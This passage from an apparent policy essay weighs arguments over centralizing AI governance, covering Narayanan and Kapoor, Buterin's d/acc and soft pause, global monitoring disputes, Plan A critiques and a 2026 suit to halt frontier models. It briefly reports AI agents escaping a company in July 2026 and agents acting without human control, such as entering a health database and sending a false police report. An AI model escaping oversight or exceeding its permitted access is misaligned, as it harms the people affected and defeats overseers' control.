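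The argument about fragility is convincing against a monopoly and against licensing so strict that only a few developers remain. OpenAI's accident in July 2026 also supports it. The escaped agents belonged to a leading company that would surely have held a license, so keeping other companies out would not have prevented the breach.

The claim that limits won't hold is weaker for frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor say that well-funded organizations and governments can easily afford to train the best models, but Europe's new joint laboratory will start with far less money than one frontier training run is likely to cost in 2028. Their 2026 essay says that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Advanced chips come close, since a single company makes the machines that print them. Kapoor and Narayanan's stronger argument is that rivals can match frontier abilities within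 months, so restricting the leaders gains only a little time.

They are less convincing when they treat monitoring as a form of centralization. They discuss data center surveillance as a way to enforce nonproliferation, and object that it becomes impractical as training gets cheaper. That is a problem for a government trying to stop everyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, as MIRI's shrinking limit on unmonitored chips illustrates. But a government that only wants to know what the largest developers are doing can ignore small clusters, and its reporting rules would not reduce the number of companies.

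Krier similarly groups Plan A's network taps, which let inspectors see the traffic in a data center, with the power to shut down chips. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the taps would spread power, because the public and foreign governments would gain information too. A tap alone can't stop anyone from training a model, but officials who can also shut down the chips can do much more about what they find.

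The 2026 essay gives three signs that a government response is "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for those harms, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan consider US chip export controls "a modest intervention", so they distinguish between restrictions even within the category they oppose. They ask supporters of stronger measures to say in advance where they would stop, such as whether they would also require approval for every model release or restrict researchers from moving abroad. If supporters don't set a limit, Kapoor and Narayanan expect demands for government power to grow along with AI's abilities.

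Much of the disagreement is over whether superintelligence is coming. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that if it were, limiting AI to a handful of organizations that governments could watch would look appealing and might even be necessary. They also admit that some of their recommendations, such as promoting competition and open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing those policies cautiously and being ready to change course. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 would say it is already time to change course.

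### Buterin's case for decentralized defense

In his 2023 essay, Buterin attacks the Multinational AGI Consortium, a proposal that really would centralize AI development, and he describes it accurately. He argues that if the consortium succeeded in building superintelligence, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. Forethought later reached a similar conclusion about such projects.

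His practical objection is that people don't trust any particular institution with so much power. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather have one entity monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everyone. The polls were small and Twitter respondents aren't representative of the public, but the majority chose the delay in all nine, even though the options varied.

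Buterin exaggerates when he calls this the default path that many people worried about AI suggest. Three people proposed the consortium, and ControlAI, which one of them leads, now wants a universal ban.

Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", short for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration. Governments and donors would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. For example, better ventilation and air filters would slow a pandemic, so officials would have less reason to impose lockdowns. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves a statement cryptographically without revealing the information behind it, could show that someone is a citizen without revealing who they are. Buterin argues that free societies do well when defense is easy, and that when attack is easier, people either fight until the strongest takes over or accept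 a protector who never gives up control.

Some AI safety advocates liked this approach, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* called it more nuanced than the movement to accelerate all technology. But others pointed out that these defenses could take decades to build, while superintelligence might be only six years away. Buterin considered this the most compelling reply to his first essay, and in his second he asked what regulation he would support if time were that short.

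He was wary of laws like California's SB 1047, though he rejected the common complaint that it threatened open-source AI. The bill's cost threshold was so high that it might not have covered even Meta's Llama 3. He thought the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of its time, citing DeepSeek's $6 million training run and the shift of costs from training to use. He also expected governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. None of these objections is to centralization, so criticizing thresholds does not necessarily mean fearing concentrated power.

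Buterin preferred to start with legal liability, especially for users. He also proposed a much stronger measure, a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, according to Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button to cut AI*. If that compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a 90% cut would set it back almost two and a half years, and a 99% cut almost five.

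Buterin's proposed pause would not give any AI company a monopoly. But someone would have to decide when to begin it, and governments would first need some control over most of the world's AI chips. His proposal therefore concentrates authority more than SB 1047 would have, even though he is one of the best-known critics of centralized AI.

### The 2023 dispute over global surveillance

In 2023 a writer on an AI safety forum tried to reassure readers that no one was proposing a global surveillance state. A commenter replied with a tweet in which someone who worked on AI policy wrote that any plausible solution for a world with AGI would involve global surveillance, globally centralized power, or both. The tweet was a prediction, not a proposal, but the commenter thought it made the fear reasonable.

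The writer had cited a technical paper by Yonadav Shavit as evidence that governments could monitor AI training without invading people's privacy. The commenter pointed out that the paper offered only a high-level design and a list of unsolved problems. Even if researchers solved them, a government might choose a more intrusive system. Monitoring large data centers would also fail if developers learned to train models on scattered computers connected through the internet, and the commenter expected governments to respond to that with closer surveillance.

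The commenter worried most that, if AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, a government that decides which systems may exist could deny its opponents the most valuable resource in the world. The commenter accepted that the monitoring might still be necessary to prevent something worse, but wanted its supporters to admit the danger.

The writer was right that the best-known technical proposals of 2023 concerned chips and data centers, not people, but later plans went further. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty would monitor AI researchers as well as data centers, and would restrict research on training across scattered sites, the gap the commenter had described. By then it was no longer accurate to say that nobody proposed intrusive monitoring on a global scale, though it would be an exaggeration to say the draft would create a global surveillance state, since it would exempt home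 computers at first.

1a3orn's privacy objection to Plan A is also about monitoring itself. 1a3orn assumes that most AI will run in large data centers and asks who can read what people type. The objection would be just as strong if a hundred companies owned those data centers, so Plan A's supporters can't answer it by promising that ten companies will survive.

One of them replied that few people run open-weight models on their own machines today, so a ban on new ones would reduce privacy only a little. 1a3orn answered that a medium-sized company can run such a model on servers it controls, and that consumers can buy access from services that specialize in privacy. He also compared private AI to encryption. If many ordinary people use encryption, the police can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and everyone else can switch to it if they need to. This is a good argument against banning open-weight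 models or reading customers' conversations. It gives little reason to oppose requiring companies to report their largest training runs, because those reports need not contain anything customers wrote.

### Kokotajlo's concession

In the same exchange, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project complained that critics approached Plan A with a stereotype of AI safety advocates as people who cared only about preventing an AI takeover and would concentrate power enormously to do it. He conceded that the stereotype "has some basis in reality", because various people in AI safety had made proposals like that in the past. He added that the current plans of Anthropic and OpenAI were basically the same or worse.

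Kokotajlo did not name the proposals, but the Multinational AGI Consortium fits his description. Krier gives an older example from 2018, when he worked for the British government. He says a prominent AI safety organization, which he does not name, told him that researchers should solve alignment and then hand the solution to the United Nations to apply everywhere. Plan A denies that it resembles this proposal.

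The concession is credible because it goes against Kokotajlo's own side, though it also makes Plan A look better by comparison. It suggests that critics who remember the earlier proposals have a real basis for concern. They would be wrong, however, to assume that every new proposal has the same aim.

### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to have a judge stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The best known is Public Citizen, a consumer group that has spent decades fighting corporate influence in Washington. The others are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

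The plaintiffs allege under California's Unfair Competition Law that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, including computer systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists cases in which AI agents acted without human control, such as by gaining access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them, including Anthropic's statement to investors two days before the suit that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

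Public Citizen is very unlikely to be acting for the AI companies. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others warned in 2026 about AI-enabled cyberattacks, the group accused them of hypocrisy for issuing the warning while fighting safeguards (Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI 'Warning' Letter*). It is now asking for a stricter limit on those companies than GovAI's researchers or the Center for AI Safety have proposed. Opposition to corporate power can therefore lead to support for a halt, as well as for open models and more competition.

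An order against these five companies would not protect them from competitors, because Amazon, Microsoft and developers in China are not defendants and could keep training models and catch up. But it would give one state court authority over most of America's frontier AI development. All the defendants except Meta also face the opposite complaint in the subscribers' collusion suit.
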